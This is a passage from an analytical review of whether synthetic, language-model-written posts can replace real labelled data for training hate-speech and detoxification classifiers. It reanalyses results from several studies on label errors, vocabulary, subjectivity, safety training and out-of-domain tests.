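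The filter may have removed the doubtful cases along with the mislabelled ones. If only clearly hateful and clearly harmless paraphrases remain, a few hundred examples may be enough to separate them, and the imbalance matters less. A control could test this by training RoBERTa Large on about 400 real hateful posts and 19,800 real harmless ones, but the paper does not include one. If that model also scored about 0.80, the paper's result would mostly reflect how few hateful posts this corpus requires.

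The real posts also influence the new classifier through the filter, which was trained on all of them. The filter keeps a paraphrase only if its prediction matches the human label, so the new classifier partly copies the old one.

Casula and colleagues also cite an earlier study, *Don't Augment, Rewrite?* (Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli, 2024), as a case where classifiers trained on synthetic text did about as well as those trained on real text, and sometimes better. The synthetic posts there were also rewritten from existing ones, so the method still depended on labelled originals.

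### One generator per class, on six datasets

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz got much more varied results with posts that GPT-3 wrote from scratch after being trained on each class. For each dataset, they used whichever type of classifier had done best on the real data, either BERT, multilingual BERT, or HateBERT, which is BERT trained further on hateful Reddit comments. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the real training posts into five parts and tests on each in turn. They then repeated everything with the classes balanced by discarding posts from the larger one.

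The table gives the mean macro F1 over the five folds, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Dataset | Real, all posts | Synthetic, all posts | Real, balanced | Synthetic, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval | 65.8 (15.3) | 77.8 (6.7) | 82.1 (0.2) | 82.5 (0.9) |
| Founta | 65.9 (17.1) | 75.9 (1.3) | 85.1 (0.6) | 83.1 (2.2) |
| GermEval | 52.3 (15.7) | 36.2 (0.2) | 56.9 (13.0) | 61.0 (5.0) |
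| PCL | 64.2 (9.4) | 62.7 (4.2) | 81.5 (1.9) | 73.4 (1.6) |
| Davidson | 92.4 (0.6) | 45.7 (2.3) | 92.6 (1.0) | 75.7 (3.5) |
| Stormfront | 70.5 (12.9) | 50.7 (2.2) | 84.4 (2.8) | 40.3 (14.9) |

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz compared real and synthetic training with paired t-tests. Because they made twelve comparisons, they divided the 5% threshold by twelve and required p < 0.0042. The four significant differences were all losses for synthetic training, in both Davidson comparisons, balanced Stormfront and balanced PCL. They found no significant loss on Founta, HatEval or GermEval.

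"No significant loss" means very little here. With five folds and such a strict threshold, the average gap has to be about 2.6 times the standard deviation of the per-fold gaps to count as significant. With all the posts, the synthetic-trained classifier scored 20 points lower on Stormfront, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.017). On GermEval with all posts, the synthetic-trained classifier had an average recall of exactly 50% in every fold, which means that it gave every comment the same label. This loss was not significant either, because the real-trained classifier's scores varied so much across folds.

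Some of that variation probably comes from failed training runs. A classifier that labels every Founta post harmless scores about 48. Two such runs and three normal ones at about 78 would give a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 16, almost exactly the figures in the table for real posts. The ten-point gain from synthetic posts on Founta is therefore probably due to failed baseline runs, and the twelve-point gain on HatEval looks similar. The balanced columns are a better guide because the baselines trained on real posts are stable there for every dataset except GermEval. In those columns, synthetic posts match real ones on HatEval but score 2 points lower on Founta, 8 on PCL, 17 on Davidson and 44 on Stormfront.

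Failed runs may also explain the Stormfront figure. If four of the five synthetic-trained classifiers had given every sentence the same label, which scores 33.3 on balanced data, and the fifth had scored 68, the mean would be 40 and the standard deviation about 15. The collapse would then be partly a training problem that a different learning rate or random seed might fix. But even a score of 68 would be 16 points below the real-data baseline.

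On Davidson, the main problem was the shortage of toxic posts after filtering. When trained on all the synthetic posts, the classifier had an average recall over the two classes of 48.6%, no better than giving every tweet the same label. Balancing the classes raised this to 76.5%. Recall is a safer comparison here than macro F1, because macro F1 depends on the class balance of the test set and the balanced version was evidently also tested on balanced folds. Balancing left only about 3,000 training posts, so the remaining gap to the real data may be due as much to the quantity of synthetic posts as to their quality.

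Even the tie on HatEval probably overstates how well the synthetic posts work. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz took the folds from the same real training posts they had used to train the generators and the filter, so the synthetic posts could contain phrases from the test fold, whereas a classifier trained on real posts never saw its test fold. HatEval's official test set is also much harder than the folds. HateBERT trained on balanced real posts scored 82.1 on the folds and 49.0 on the official test, so a tie on the folds does not guarantee a tie on the official test.

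The paper reports several of its own errors. In GermEval, 75 of the 609 test comments also appeared in the training data, as did 163 of Founta's 11,764 test tweets. The HatEval tweets used to train GPT-3 mistakenly included Spanish ones, although no Spanish text reached the classifiers. Four of the six datasets may also have been in GPT-3's pretraining data. The train-test overlaps affect the official test sets rather than the folds, so they do not explain the scores in the table. Still, each of the three datasets without a significant loss has one of these errors.

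### Replacing the toxic half of a pair

In both experiments, wrong labels and imbalanced classes make it hard to tell how much harm the synthetic wording itself does. Text detoxification, in which a model rewrites a toxic sentence as a neutral one, comes closer to isolating that effect. Its training data are pairs of sentences without class labels, so neither problem arises.

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, started from ParaDetox, a set of human-written pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. They kept the neutral half of each pair and had five open models write a new toxic half. They did the same with negative film reviews from SST-2, a sentiment-analysis dataset. They then trained BART, a model that turns one text into another, on each resulting set and tested it on ParaDetox's human-written test sentences.

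The evaluation scores each output on three things: whether it is neutral, whether it keeps the meaning, and whether it is fluent. A joint score combines them. The ranges cover the five generators:

| Source of the toxic half | Neutrality | Meaning | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (ParaDetox) | 0.889 | 0.634 | 0.865 | 0.481 |
| Models, from ParaDetox's neutral sentences | 0.794–0.868 | 0.619–0.645 | 0.844–0.862 | 0.428–0.459 |
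| Models, from SST-2 reviews | 0.812–0.875 | 0.472–0.559 | 0.764–0.801 | 0.322–0.362 |

With ParaDetox as the source, training on synthetic toxic text lowered the joint score by 5% to 11%. Neutrality fell most, which means the trained model more often left toxic wording in place. Larger generators did better than smaller ones from the same family, but the best result came from Cogito v1, which has 8 billion parameters.

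The SST-2 losses of 25% to 33% are a poorer measure of the effect of synthetic text because they also reflect a change of subject, from the film reviews the model was trained on to the social-media comments it was tested on. Adding insults to an already negative review also tends to change its meaning, which probably explains why the meaning score fell so far.

Pletenev and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to compare outputs side by side. Leaving out ties, it chose the model trained on human text in 51% to 62% of cases, with practically no difference at the lower end.

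The 5% to 11% loss is similar to the 5% to 7% drop in macro F1 for Casula's unfiltered paraphrases. The scores are on different scales, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But the detoxification result is evidence that models learn less from synthetic toxic text than from human text, even when labels and class balance cannot explain the difference.

### Is there a cliff at the last step?

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) most closely measured how many real examples are needed when purely synthetic data fall short, though for tasks other than hate-speech detection. It used four fact-verification datasets, where a model decides whether a text supports a claim, and four question-answering datasets. For every human-written example, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a synthetic one from the same source text. Ashok and May then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on mixtures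 of the human and synthetic examples, keeping the total number fixed, and tested it on human-written examples.

On almost all the datasets, performance fell only slightly until the synthetic share reached 90%, then dropped sharply. To see where the drop began, Ashok and May fixed the training set at 5,000 examples (500 for one small dataset) and compared synthetic shares of 95%, 97.5% and 100%. Models trained on 97.5% synthetic data did clearly better than those trained on 100%, so 125 human examples out of 5,000 made a reliable difference.

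The pattern held across changes to the trained model, the generator and the prompting method. It also held for Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian, although the drop began at different shares of synthetic posts. With 1,000 training examples the results were noisier, and in a minority of cases the human examples did not help.

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples would match a small human addition. They trained on synthetic sets of various sizes and fitted a curve to the scores,

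y = a₀ + a₁ log x

where x is the number of synthetic examples and y the score. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new score y*, and solved for the purely synthetic set that would reach it, x* = exp((y* − a₀)/a₁). The median number of extra synthetic examples was about 240 for FEVER, 6,000 for ROPES, 16,900 for WANLI and 36,900 for FairyTaleQA. The large figures extrapolate well beyond the sets they trained on, and the researchers advise against taking them literally. On three of the four datasets, though, a human example was worth at least thirty synthetic ones.

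Ashok and May avoided class imbalance, one of the problems in the hate-speech experiments, by telling GPT-3.5-Turbo which label each claim should have. Without this instruction, it made about 90% of its claims true, compared with 33% to 60% in the original datasets. The drop at 100% synthetic data is thus not a result of class imbalance, whereas much of the collapse on Davidson was. However, each prompt contained three examples from the human training set, so even the 100% mixture drew on human data.

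Hate-speech results show a similar sharp drop in one clear case. The slot-filling models that Calabrese and colleagues trained on PLEAD and U-PLEAD had most of their decline in performance when the last 10% of real data was replaced. The whole-post classifiers in the same experiment began to decline much earlier. In the WhatsApp experiment of Kazemi and colleagues, BERT also did much worse with 100% synthetic data than with 80% when GPT-4 wrote the messages, but probably because GPT-4 wrote few harmful ones.

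The other hate-speech studies tested no synthetic shares close to 100%, so they cannot settle the question. Casula and colleagues trained RoBERTa Large on the unfiltered paraphrases together with all the real posts, and it scored between 0.809 and 0.812, level with training on real posts alone. That many real posts made up for the whole loss from the paraphrases, but nobody knows whether a few hundred would have done the same.

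Ashok and May also trained models on some fact-verification datasets and tested them on another. Performance still fell as the synthetic share rose, but it fell steadily, with no sharp drop when the last few human examples were removed. Keeping a few human examples therefore seems to help mostly by teaching a model patterns specific to one dataset, such as how many phrases PLEAD's annotators mark in a post.

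The same remedy might work for classifiers trained on paraphrases, which caught plenty of hate but flagged too many harmless posts. Their decision threshold was in the wrong place, and a small set of real posts could correct it. If the problem is instead that the synthetic posts lack certain insults, topics or kinds of sarcasm, a hundred real posts will not contain enough of them to help.

If abusive posts are rare, labelling even a small balanced set of real posts takes many more labels than the set contains. At the 8 cents per label that Hakimi and colleagues paid, labelling 125 posts would cost $10. But if 3% of posts are abusive, a random sample of 125 would contain only about four abusive ones. Finding 62, enough for a balanced set, would take about 2,000 labels and cost about $165. That is still far cheaper than labelling a full training set, so a team that can collect real posts has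 little reason to train only on synthetic ones.

### When there are few real posts to begin with

In many languages a team has no large labelled dataset to replace. A classifier trained on synthetic posts is then compared with one trained on a handful of real posts, a much weaker baseline than those above. Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues studied this situation in Hindi and Vietnamese in *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (2023). They conclude that a model trained on synthetic data can match, and sometimes beat, one trained only on the available real samples.

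They started with 450 real non-hateful posts and 100 real hateful ones, and added between 50 and 350 hateful posts from one of three sources:

- Machine translation turned English hateful posts into the target language.
- Contextual entity substitution also translated English posts, but replaced the targets, names and insults with local ones. Native speakers compiled the lists of replacements.
- BLOOM, an open multilingual language model with 3 billion parameters in the version they used, wrote a new post after reading five real ones.

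For comparison, they added the same numbers of real hateful posts. They trained multilingual BERT three times on each set and tested it on real posts. The table gives macro F1, averaged over the seven sizes of addition:

| Hateful posts added to the first 100 | Hindi | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 64.3 |
| Real posts | 87.2 | 65.8 |
| Machine translation | 84.7 | 63.0 |
| Contextual entity substitution | 85.5 | 62.4 |
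| Posts written by BLOOM | 84.9 | 63.9 |

In Hindi, the synthetic posts helped a little. Contextual entity substitution beat the 100-post baseline at every size, by one point on average, or about 40% of the gain from real posts. Its best score, 86.0 with 350 synthetic posts, was close to the 85.8 reached with 50 additional real posts. By that comparison, it took about seven synthetic posts to match one real post, within the range of six to 15 estimated from the WhatsApp experiment.

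The Vietnamese results do not support the conclusion. Of 21 sets with synthetic additions, only one beat the baseline, by 0.2 points. Across both languages, synthetic posts outscored an equal number of real ones in one comparison out of 42. That was in Vietnamese at the largest size, where the classifier with 450 real hateful posts scored below the 100-post baseline. With three training runs per set, differences of this size could easily be noise.

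None of these training sets was fully synthetic either. Each kept the 450 real non-hateful posts and the 100 real hateful ones, so at most 39% of its posts were synthetic. Khullar and colleagues therefore show that synthetic posts can add something to a very small real dataset, but not that they can replace it.

Adding hateful posts also raises their share of the data from 18% to as much as 50%. The experiment does not include a comparison run that upsamples the 100 real hateful posts to the same share, so the Hindi gain may come from the new class balance rather than the new texts.

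These methods still depend on human labelling. The translated posts rely on thousands of human-labelled English posts, and contextual entity substitution also needed native speakers and 200 more annotated posts to build its word lists. For a language with almost no labelled hate speech, reusing English labels saves annotation work because those labels already exist. BLOOM needed only the 100 real posts, and it did best of the three synthetic methods in Vietnamese, which had twice as much text as Hindi in BLOOM's pretraining data.

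## Why do synthetic posts teach a classifier less than real ones?

In the WhatsApp and Hindi experiments, a classifier needed between six and fifteen synthetic posts to gain as much as from one real post. Researchers blame wrong labels, the vocabulary and lack of variety of machine-written text, the subjectivity of the task, and the safety training of the models that write the posts. These causes overlap. For instance, a model that avoids slurs also tends to turn hateful posts into harmless ones, which makes their labels wrong. Few experiments have varied one cause while holding the others fixed.

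### Paraphrases that no longer match their labels

Wrong labels are the best-documented problem. Two annotators who specialised in online language and hate speech checked 3,000 paraphrases for Casula and colleagues and found that almost half had changed label, mostly to not hateful. Their agreement on the hate label, corrected for chance, was 0.70 (Krippendorff's alpha). With two classes, this means they disagreed on at most 15% of posts, far fewer than changed label.

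However, the two specialists labelled only the paraphrases, and their labels were compared with those of the corpus's original crowd annotators. If the specialists were more lenient than the crowd, some labels would have changed even without any rewriting. Having the specialists relabel the original posts too would have shown how many.

Refusals and other failed outputs explain only a small part of the changes. The annotators counted all these outputs as not hateful, but there were only about 300, compared with roughly 1,400 changed labels. Even if every failed output came from a hateful post, more than three quarters of the changes would still be in paraphrases that the models did write.

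The annotated sample was half hateful by design, but only 26% of the training set was, so the training set contained a smaller share of wrong labels. If 70% of the hateful originals and 20% of the others changed label when paraphrased, 45% of the sample would be mislabelled, compared with a third of the training set, including 70% of its posts labelled hateful. RoBERTa Large lost only 4 to 6 points of macro F1 when trained on these paraphrases, so the errors can't have acted like random noise. A softened paraphrase usually keeps the topic of its original and often some of its hostility, so the label inherited from the original is still informative, even where the annotators judged it wrong.

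Casula and colleagues did not retrain a classifier on the corrected labels. Their classifier filter comes closest to such a test, but it favours texts that resemble the corpus as well as discarding doubtful labels. Either effect could have raised the in-domain scores.

Clearer evidence shows that wrong labels alone can do great damage. When Lu and Smith replaced the human labels on real multi-class e-commerce texts with labels from a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 66.1%. With labels from a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 92.7%.

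### Neutral words in place of slurs

Paraphrasing also changes the words that mark a post as hateful. Casula and colleagues listed the ten words most strongly associated with the hateful class for each of seven kinds of target, such as religion or disability. In the real posts, profanity and slurs dominate most of the lists. In Mixtral's paraphrases, the slurs are gone from all seven lists, "individuals" appears in every one, and "woman" and "women" appear in three. The list for sexuality includes "derogatory" and "term", which suggests that Mixtral sometimes referred to an insult instead of using it.

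Casula and colleagues worry that a classifier trained on such posts will treat "woman" or "homosexual" as a sign of hate. They left testing this for future work, but it would be consistent with the extra false alarms from the classifiers trained on unfiltered paraphrases. Those classifiers also caught more hate, so the lack of slurs in the training data seems to have reduced detection little, if at all. RoBERTa had probably learned what slurs mean during pretraining.

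Changed vocabulary is one reason that people can recognise machine-written posts. The same two annotators read 500 texts, three quarters of them synthetic, without knowing the proportion. They identified the source correctly 88% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by calling every text synthetic. They recognised 87% of Llama-2's texts, 90% of Mistral's and 92% of Mixtral's, often because of convoluted sentences and oddly polite wording. Few texts had bad grammar (1% to 2%) or factual errors about the world (4% to 5%).

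Classifiers can also tell synthetic posts from real ones. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine open models write replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained BERT to separate them from real replies. BERT was right at least 85% of the time, and still 70% to 80% of the time after the researchers tuned the output to look more human. On all three platforms, a toxicity score was among the most useful features for telling the two apart.

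This could harm a classifier trained on a mixture of real and synthetic posts. For example, nearly all of GPT-4's WhatsApp messages had a harmless label, so in a mixture GPT-4's style predicts "harmless". BERT could lower its training error by learning that style, but this wouldn't help it classify a test set of real messages. Nobody has measured how much classifiers rely on this cue. One way to measure it would be to check whether a classifier's errors change when every class has the same proportion of synthetic posts.

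### A narrower range of insults

Pletenev and colleagues attribute the losses in their detoxification experiment to repetition. They counted the different insults in the toxic half of each training set, and the different insults that remained after each trained model had tried to clean up the test sentences. The synthetic sets in this table all start from ParaDetox's neutral sentences:

| Source of the toxic half | Different insults in training data | Different insults left in the test output | Joint score |
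|---|---|---|---|
| People | 390 | 34 | 0.481 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 367 | 36 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 342 | 45 | 0.434 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 320 | 45 | 0.428 |
| Cogito v1, 8 billion | 310 | 36 | 0.459 |
| Llama 3, 72 billion | 293 | 37 | 0.451 |

The human-written set has the most variety and the best score, as Pletenev and colleagues would expect. Among the five synthetic sets, however, variety and score are practically uncorrelated. Cogito's data, with 310 insults, gave the best synthetic result, while data from the smaller Qwen3 model had slightly more variety and gave the worst.

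They also found that the generators overuse certain words. Qwen3's larger model used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most common term in the human data appeared 6,080 times. But that model's data gave the second-best synthetic result. Llama 3's smaller model shows no such skew, since its most common term accounts for 41% of the uses of its top five terms, against 42% in the human data. A shortage of insults may therefore be part of the problem, but the counts do not show that it is the main part.

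Machine-written tweets show a similar lack of variety. *When Detection Fails* (2025) compared 11,000 of them with as many human ones and found that tweets from models without further training on real tweets generally have a lower type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. These models also wrote longer tweets with too many hashtags. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so some of the difference may come from length rather than a poorer vocabulary.

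Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of variety most directly, by changing it while keeping the training set the same size. They trained DeBERTa-v3 on 10,000 PersonaHate texts about five identity groups, split equally between the two classes and written by either one language model or eight. Using eight models raised the average F1 on four outside datasets by 3.9 points over five training runs (p = 0.004). F1 rose on all three human-written datasets, by 2.0 points on HateXplain, 4.6 on Measuring Hate Speech and 8.3 on Davidson. The fourth dataset is machine-written.

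Posts from different generators differ in attitude, length and typical mistakes as well as wording. The experiment therefore shows that using several generators helps on outside datasets, but it doesn't show which of these differences matters or whether the variety would help on an in-domain test.

Asking a model to write as a particular persona also makes its texts more varied. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini personas, the average distance between the embeddings of its texts rose from 0.42 to 0.58. Texts tended to differ more when their personas differed more (rank correlation 0.61).

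### Tasks on which people disagree

Even varied and correctly labelled posts might fail to teach a judgement that people themselves make inconsistently. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tested this idea on ten classification tasks:

1. They showed crowdworkers the tasks in pairs and asked which was more objective. From 540 answers by 54 workers, they ranked the tasks by subjectivity.
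2. For each class in each task, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote 3,000 texts, either from a description alone or after seeing a few real examples from a pool of 10% of the training data.
3. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on real or synthetic texts in equal numbers, three times each, and tested them on real ones.

The table gives BERT's macro F1 on eight of the tasks. The first two are among the less subjective tasks. The last column gives the agreement between crowdworkers who labelled a sample of each task's test texts.

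| Task | Real texts | Synthetic, no examples | Synthetic, with examples | Annotators' alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.51 |
| Spam messages | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 0.27 |
| Emotion on Reddit | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 | 0.30 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 | 0.03 |
| Emotion in tweets | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 | 0.17 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 0.01 |
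| Sentiment in financial news | 83.2 | 48.2 | 70.6 | −0.03 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 | 0.06 |

When BERT was trained on synthetic texts generated without examples, it scored an average of 5.5 points lower than when trained on real texts on the four least subjective tasks, and 27.4 points lower on the other six. When the texts were generated with examples, the gaps shrank to about 4 and 11 points. Synthetic texts were also less varied than real ones, and for those generated without examples, the difference in variety was significantly larger on the six more subjective tasks.

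None of the ten datasets contains hate speech. The closest are probably those for irony, sarcasm and emotion in tweets. Synthetic data generated with examples did 9.3 points better than real data on irony, but 13.1 points worse on emotion in tweets and 26.3 points worse on sarcasm.

The humour and sarcasm results also cast doubt on subjectivity as the explanation. People agreed on these labels hardly more than by chance, but BERT predicted them with macro F1 scores of 97.0 and 89.9 after training on real texts. BERT must therefore have used patterns that readers did not, such as the habits of particular sources. The headlines in the sarcasm dataset, for example, come from a few selected sources. GPT-3.5-Turbo could not reproduce such patterns from a description of the task. If that explains the large gaps, they reflect how much a classifier gains by learning each dataset's quirks, and a few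 human examples would help for the same reason that they helped Ashok and May's models.

It is also unclear how subjective hate speech is by this measure. Agreement among Hakimi and colleagues' TikTok annotators would put their task close to news topics in subjectivity. The annotators and tasks differ too much for an exact ranking, but broadly defined hate speech may well be more subjective than hostility to immigrants.

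Li and colleagues also compared texts within each task. They measured a text's subjectivity by the share of annotators who chose the majority label. They trained BERT on synthetic texts written without examples, then computed its accuracy on texts above a rising threshold of agreement. In eight of the ten tasks, all except sarcasm and financial sentiment, accuracy rose steadily with the threshold, often with a rank correlation above 0.85.

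Those correlations make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each threshold keeps a subset of the texts that the previous one kept, so the points on the curve are not independent. Accuracy also rises with agreement for classifiers trained on real data, because disputed texts have less reliable labels, though the trend is weaker. Only the difference between the two trends concerns synthetic data, and the paper compares their slopes and correlations but does not test that difference directly.

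GPT-3.5-Turbo was the only generator, and later evidence from stronger generators is indirect. In *ToxiLab*, a small classifier trained on data from prompted Mistral reached an F1 of 0.91 at spotting references to public figures, a fairly objective task, and 0.61 at spotting hate speech. With GPT-4 as the generator, the hate-speech score rose only to 0.63. *ToxiLab* has no classifier trained on real data for comparison, so hate speech may be harder to detect whatever the training data.

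### How much does safety training explain?

Developers train language models to avoid offensive output, which could explain several of the problems at once. A model that avoids slurs will soften hateful posts, make their labels wrong and draw on a narrower set of insults. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compared four Llama and Gemma models with the versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions, and the trained version produced toxic output less often in all four cases. In the *ToxiGAN* experiments, Li and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 tended to avoid writing explicitly toxic text.

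Casula and colleagues conclude that safeguards may not be the only reason models soften hateful posts when paraphrasing them. Llama-2 Chat has official safeguards, while Mistral and Mixtral do not officially include any moderation mechanism. Mistral and Mixtral softened posts slightly less, but paraphrasing with any of the three models made the data much less hateful.

Paraphrasing itself may be another cause. A model asked to reword a post has to replace its words, and a slur has few close substitutes apart from other slurs and neutral names for the group. Instruction-tuned models have also learned a formal, helpful style in which they call people "individuals", even if they were never trained to avoid offence.

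Pletenev and colleagues generated toxic text with versions of Llama 3 and other models that researchers had modified to stop refusing. The synthetic text still contained fewer different insults than human text and produced worse detoxification models, so refusals can't explain that gap. The experiment doesn't rule out a subtler effect of safety training, because a model that no longer refuses may still tend to use the milder or more predictable wording it learned there.

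Pagan and colleagues found that BERT was less accurate at distinguishing model replies from human ones when the replies came from versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus without instruction training. This is consistent with an effect of instruction training in general. But instruction training changes a model's politeness, format and willingness to offend all at once, so comparing the two versions cannot separate the effects of these changes.

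### Newer and less restricted generators

Newer commercial models often write no hateful posts. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated a study of machine-written hate speech by sending 1,836 requests to each of nine models. GPT-4 Turbo produced no hateful texts, while GPT-4 had produced 312 in the original study. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, both new to the study, also produced none. The count for GPT-3.5 fell from 1,079 to 455. Mistral-7B produced 1,253, and four older open models produced between 742 and 874 each.

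The exact counts are less reliable than the zeros. The four older open models were the same versions as in the original study, but their counts rose by 24% to 139%. This time the model GPT-5-mini assigned the labels instead of people. When Becker and colleagues tested it on the original texts, it labelled 748 texts hateful that people had labelled harmless, and only 270 harmless that people had labelled hateful.

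A team using the newest commercial models could therefore end up with no hateful synthetic posts to train on. Smaller open models comply more often, but *ToxiLab* found that their prompted output tended to be repetitive and blunter than real hate speech often is. Using a larger model does not make the posts more realistic. In experiments by Pagan and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was no more human-like than models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

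Studies disagree about whether training a generator on real posts makes its writing more realistic. In *When Detection Fails*, this training made GPT-4o's tweets much closer to human ones on almost every linguistic measure. Pagan and colleagues found that the training did not help and sometimes made the text easier to detect, while showing a model a few examples of a user's style helped a little. Their task was harder, since each model had to imitate a particular person's reply to a particular message, and they used smaller models.

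The PersonaHate texts are the best evidence that newer methods can produce realistic posts. Three people judged each of 400 texts, and they took 59% for human writing. They gave the synthetic texts an average naturalness rating of 4.06 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for posts from HateXplain. Casula's annotators mistook only about one synthetic text in ten for human writing, but the two results are hard to compare because those annotators knew machine-written text well and judged short paraphrases rather than statements by imagined speakers.

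However, posts that pass for human-written can still be poor training data if they are mislabelled or cover too few topics, and the unrealistic posts in U-PLEAD were useful for training slot-filling models.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The conference version of the WhatsApp study also tested machine labels on real messages, so its results give a rough split of the loss between labels and text. Of the 5.7 points lost with synthetic messages, 2.4 came from replacing the labels and 3.3 from replacing the text. Each part is smaller than the sampling error of a single score on 439 messages, and the split assumes that the model labelled its own messages as accurately as it labelled the pupils'.

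The paraphrases from Casula and colleagues would support a cleaner test, because the 3,000 relabelled ones are public. Researchers could train the same classifier on four versions of those posts:

| Texts | Labels | What the classifier learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | Original | Real text, correct labels |
| Original posts | Reversed wherever the paraphrase changed label | Real text, wrong labels |
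| Paraphrases | Inherited from the originals | Synthetic text, wrong labels |
| Paraphrases | The two annotators' new labels | Synthetic text, correct labels |

If the classifier trained on relabelled paraphrases matched the one trained on real posts, wrong labels would explain the loss. If it did no better than the one trained on inherited labels, the wording would explain it. Relabelling leaves far fewer hateful paraphrases, so the researchers would also have to equalise the class balance across the four sets. Since 3,000 posts make a small training set, a full answer would require relabelling all 29,351 of Mixtral's paraphrases. People would have to read every one, which would cost about $2,400 at the price Hakimi and colleagues paid.

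A cheaper check, which needs no new labels, is to track how much probability a classifier gives to each example's assigned label during training, as *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) does. An example is hard to learn if that probability stays low, and easy if it stays high. Mislabelled paraphrases would probably be hard, and repetitive, formulaic posts easy. A synthetic set with many hard examples would then need better labels, while one full of easy examples would need more variety.

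Researchers could test the effect of vocabulary alone by masking the slurs in real posts and training a classifier on the masked posts. If its score fell as far as it does with synthetic posts, the missing slurs would be enough to explain the loss. To test the effect of safety training, they could have two versions of a model, one with instruction training and one without, rewrite the same posts, then compare how often the labels change.

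Subjectivity is the easiest possible explanation to test on existing data. The Measuring Hate Speech dataset includes every annotator's answer, so researchers could compare a classifier trained on real posts with one trained on paraphrases, scoring test posts where annotators agreed separately from those where they disagreed. If subjectivity is the cause, the gap between the two classifiers should be concentrated in the disputed posts.

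## What does replacement do on posts from elsewhere and for particular groups?

An in-domain test uses posts collected in the same way as the training posts, so a classifier can score well by learning quirks of the dataset. Suppose a team finds its hateful posts by searching for ten slurs. Nearly every hateful post in both the training and test sets then contains one of those slurs. A classifier that looks only for those words will score well but miss most of the hateful posts on a platform. Earlier work reviewed in *xList-Hate* traced many record scores to such quirks.

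Synthetic posts may not contain the ten slurs, so training on them instead of real posts could lower the in-domain score while improving the classifier everywhere else. The in-domain score can also stay stable while results on other posts get worse.

### Paraphrases and outside test sets

Casula and colleagues tested their classifiers on two outside sets. Multi-Domain Agreement has 3,057 test tweets about Black Lives Matter, Covid-19 and the 2020 US election, which annotators labelled for offensive content. The other set was HateCheck, with 3,727 constructed cases. The table gives macro F1 for RoBERTa Large, with ranges covering the three models that wrote the paraphrases:

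| Training data | Multi-Domain Agreement | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Unfiltered paraphrases | 0.675–0.687 | 0.603–0.665 |
| Filtered paraphrases | 0.525–0.539 | 0.346–0.371 |
| Real posts plus unfiltered paraphrases | 0.583–0.593 | 0.558–0.619 |
| Real posts plus filtered paraphrases | 0.527–0.531 | 0.451–0.464 |

Training on unfiltered paraphrases lowered macro F1 by 4 to 6 points in-domain but raised it by 17 to 18 points on the tweets and by 22 to 28 points on HateCheck. Training on filtered paraphrases lowered it by less than a point in-domain, but raised it by only 2 to 3 points on the tweets and did worse than training on real posts on HateCheck. A team that compared only in-domain scores would therefore have chosen the filtered set.

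The filter favoured paraphrases close to the corpus, so the synthetic posts probably kept the superficial cues that classifiers can use as shortcuts in the real posts. The filter also left few hateful examples, which probably made the new classifiers less likely to flag unfamiliar text.

Casula and colleagues suggest that models learn different shortcuts from real and synthetic posts. Collecting real posts by keyword ties their labels to particular terms, and paraphrasing breaks that link. There is a more specific reason to expect a gain on HateCheck, where many cases come from templates that pair a hostile statement with a neutral name for a group. Hateful posts in Measuring Hate Speech often rely on slurs, but the paraphrases replaced these with neutral names, which brought their vocabulary closer to HateCheck's.

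Part of the gain could also come from the classifiers flagging posts more readily. Those trained on unfiltered paraphrases flagged more posts in-domain, and flagging more helps on both outside tests, because about 69% of HateCheck's cases are hateful and "offensive" in Multi-Domain Agreement covers more than "hateful" does. Extra flagging cannot explain the whole gain, though. A classifier that flags posts at random reaches a macro F1 of at most about 0.50 on either test, whatever share it flags, so scores of 0.60 to 0.69 require some ability to tell the classes apart. The classifier trained on real posts may have had some of that ability too, but with its decision threshold in the wrong place. Scores at other thresholds would show how much of the gap adjusting the threshold could close, but Casula and colleagues do not report them.

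Adding the unfiltered paraphrases to all the real posts left the in-domain score about the same and kept nearly half of the gain on the tweets and about four fifths of the gain on HateCheck. The real posts hurt the classifier's performance outside their own domain, since it did better on both outside tests without them.

### New combinations of targets and insults

Calabrese and colleagues built TARGET to test whether models can cope with unfamiliar phrases and combinations. It has eight tests with over 1,000 posts each. Some introduce groups that PLEAD does not cover, such as pregnant people, veterans and Pacific Islanders, and others introduce insults, organisations or ways of rejecting a hateful opinion that U-PLEAD left out. The headline score is the geometric mean of micro F1 over the eight tests:

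| Model | 0% synthetic | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, slot filling | 46.94 | 50.34 | 50.51 | 46.75 |
| Gemma, whole post | 46.18 | 49.22 | 51.53 | 41.92 |
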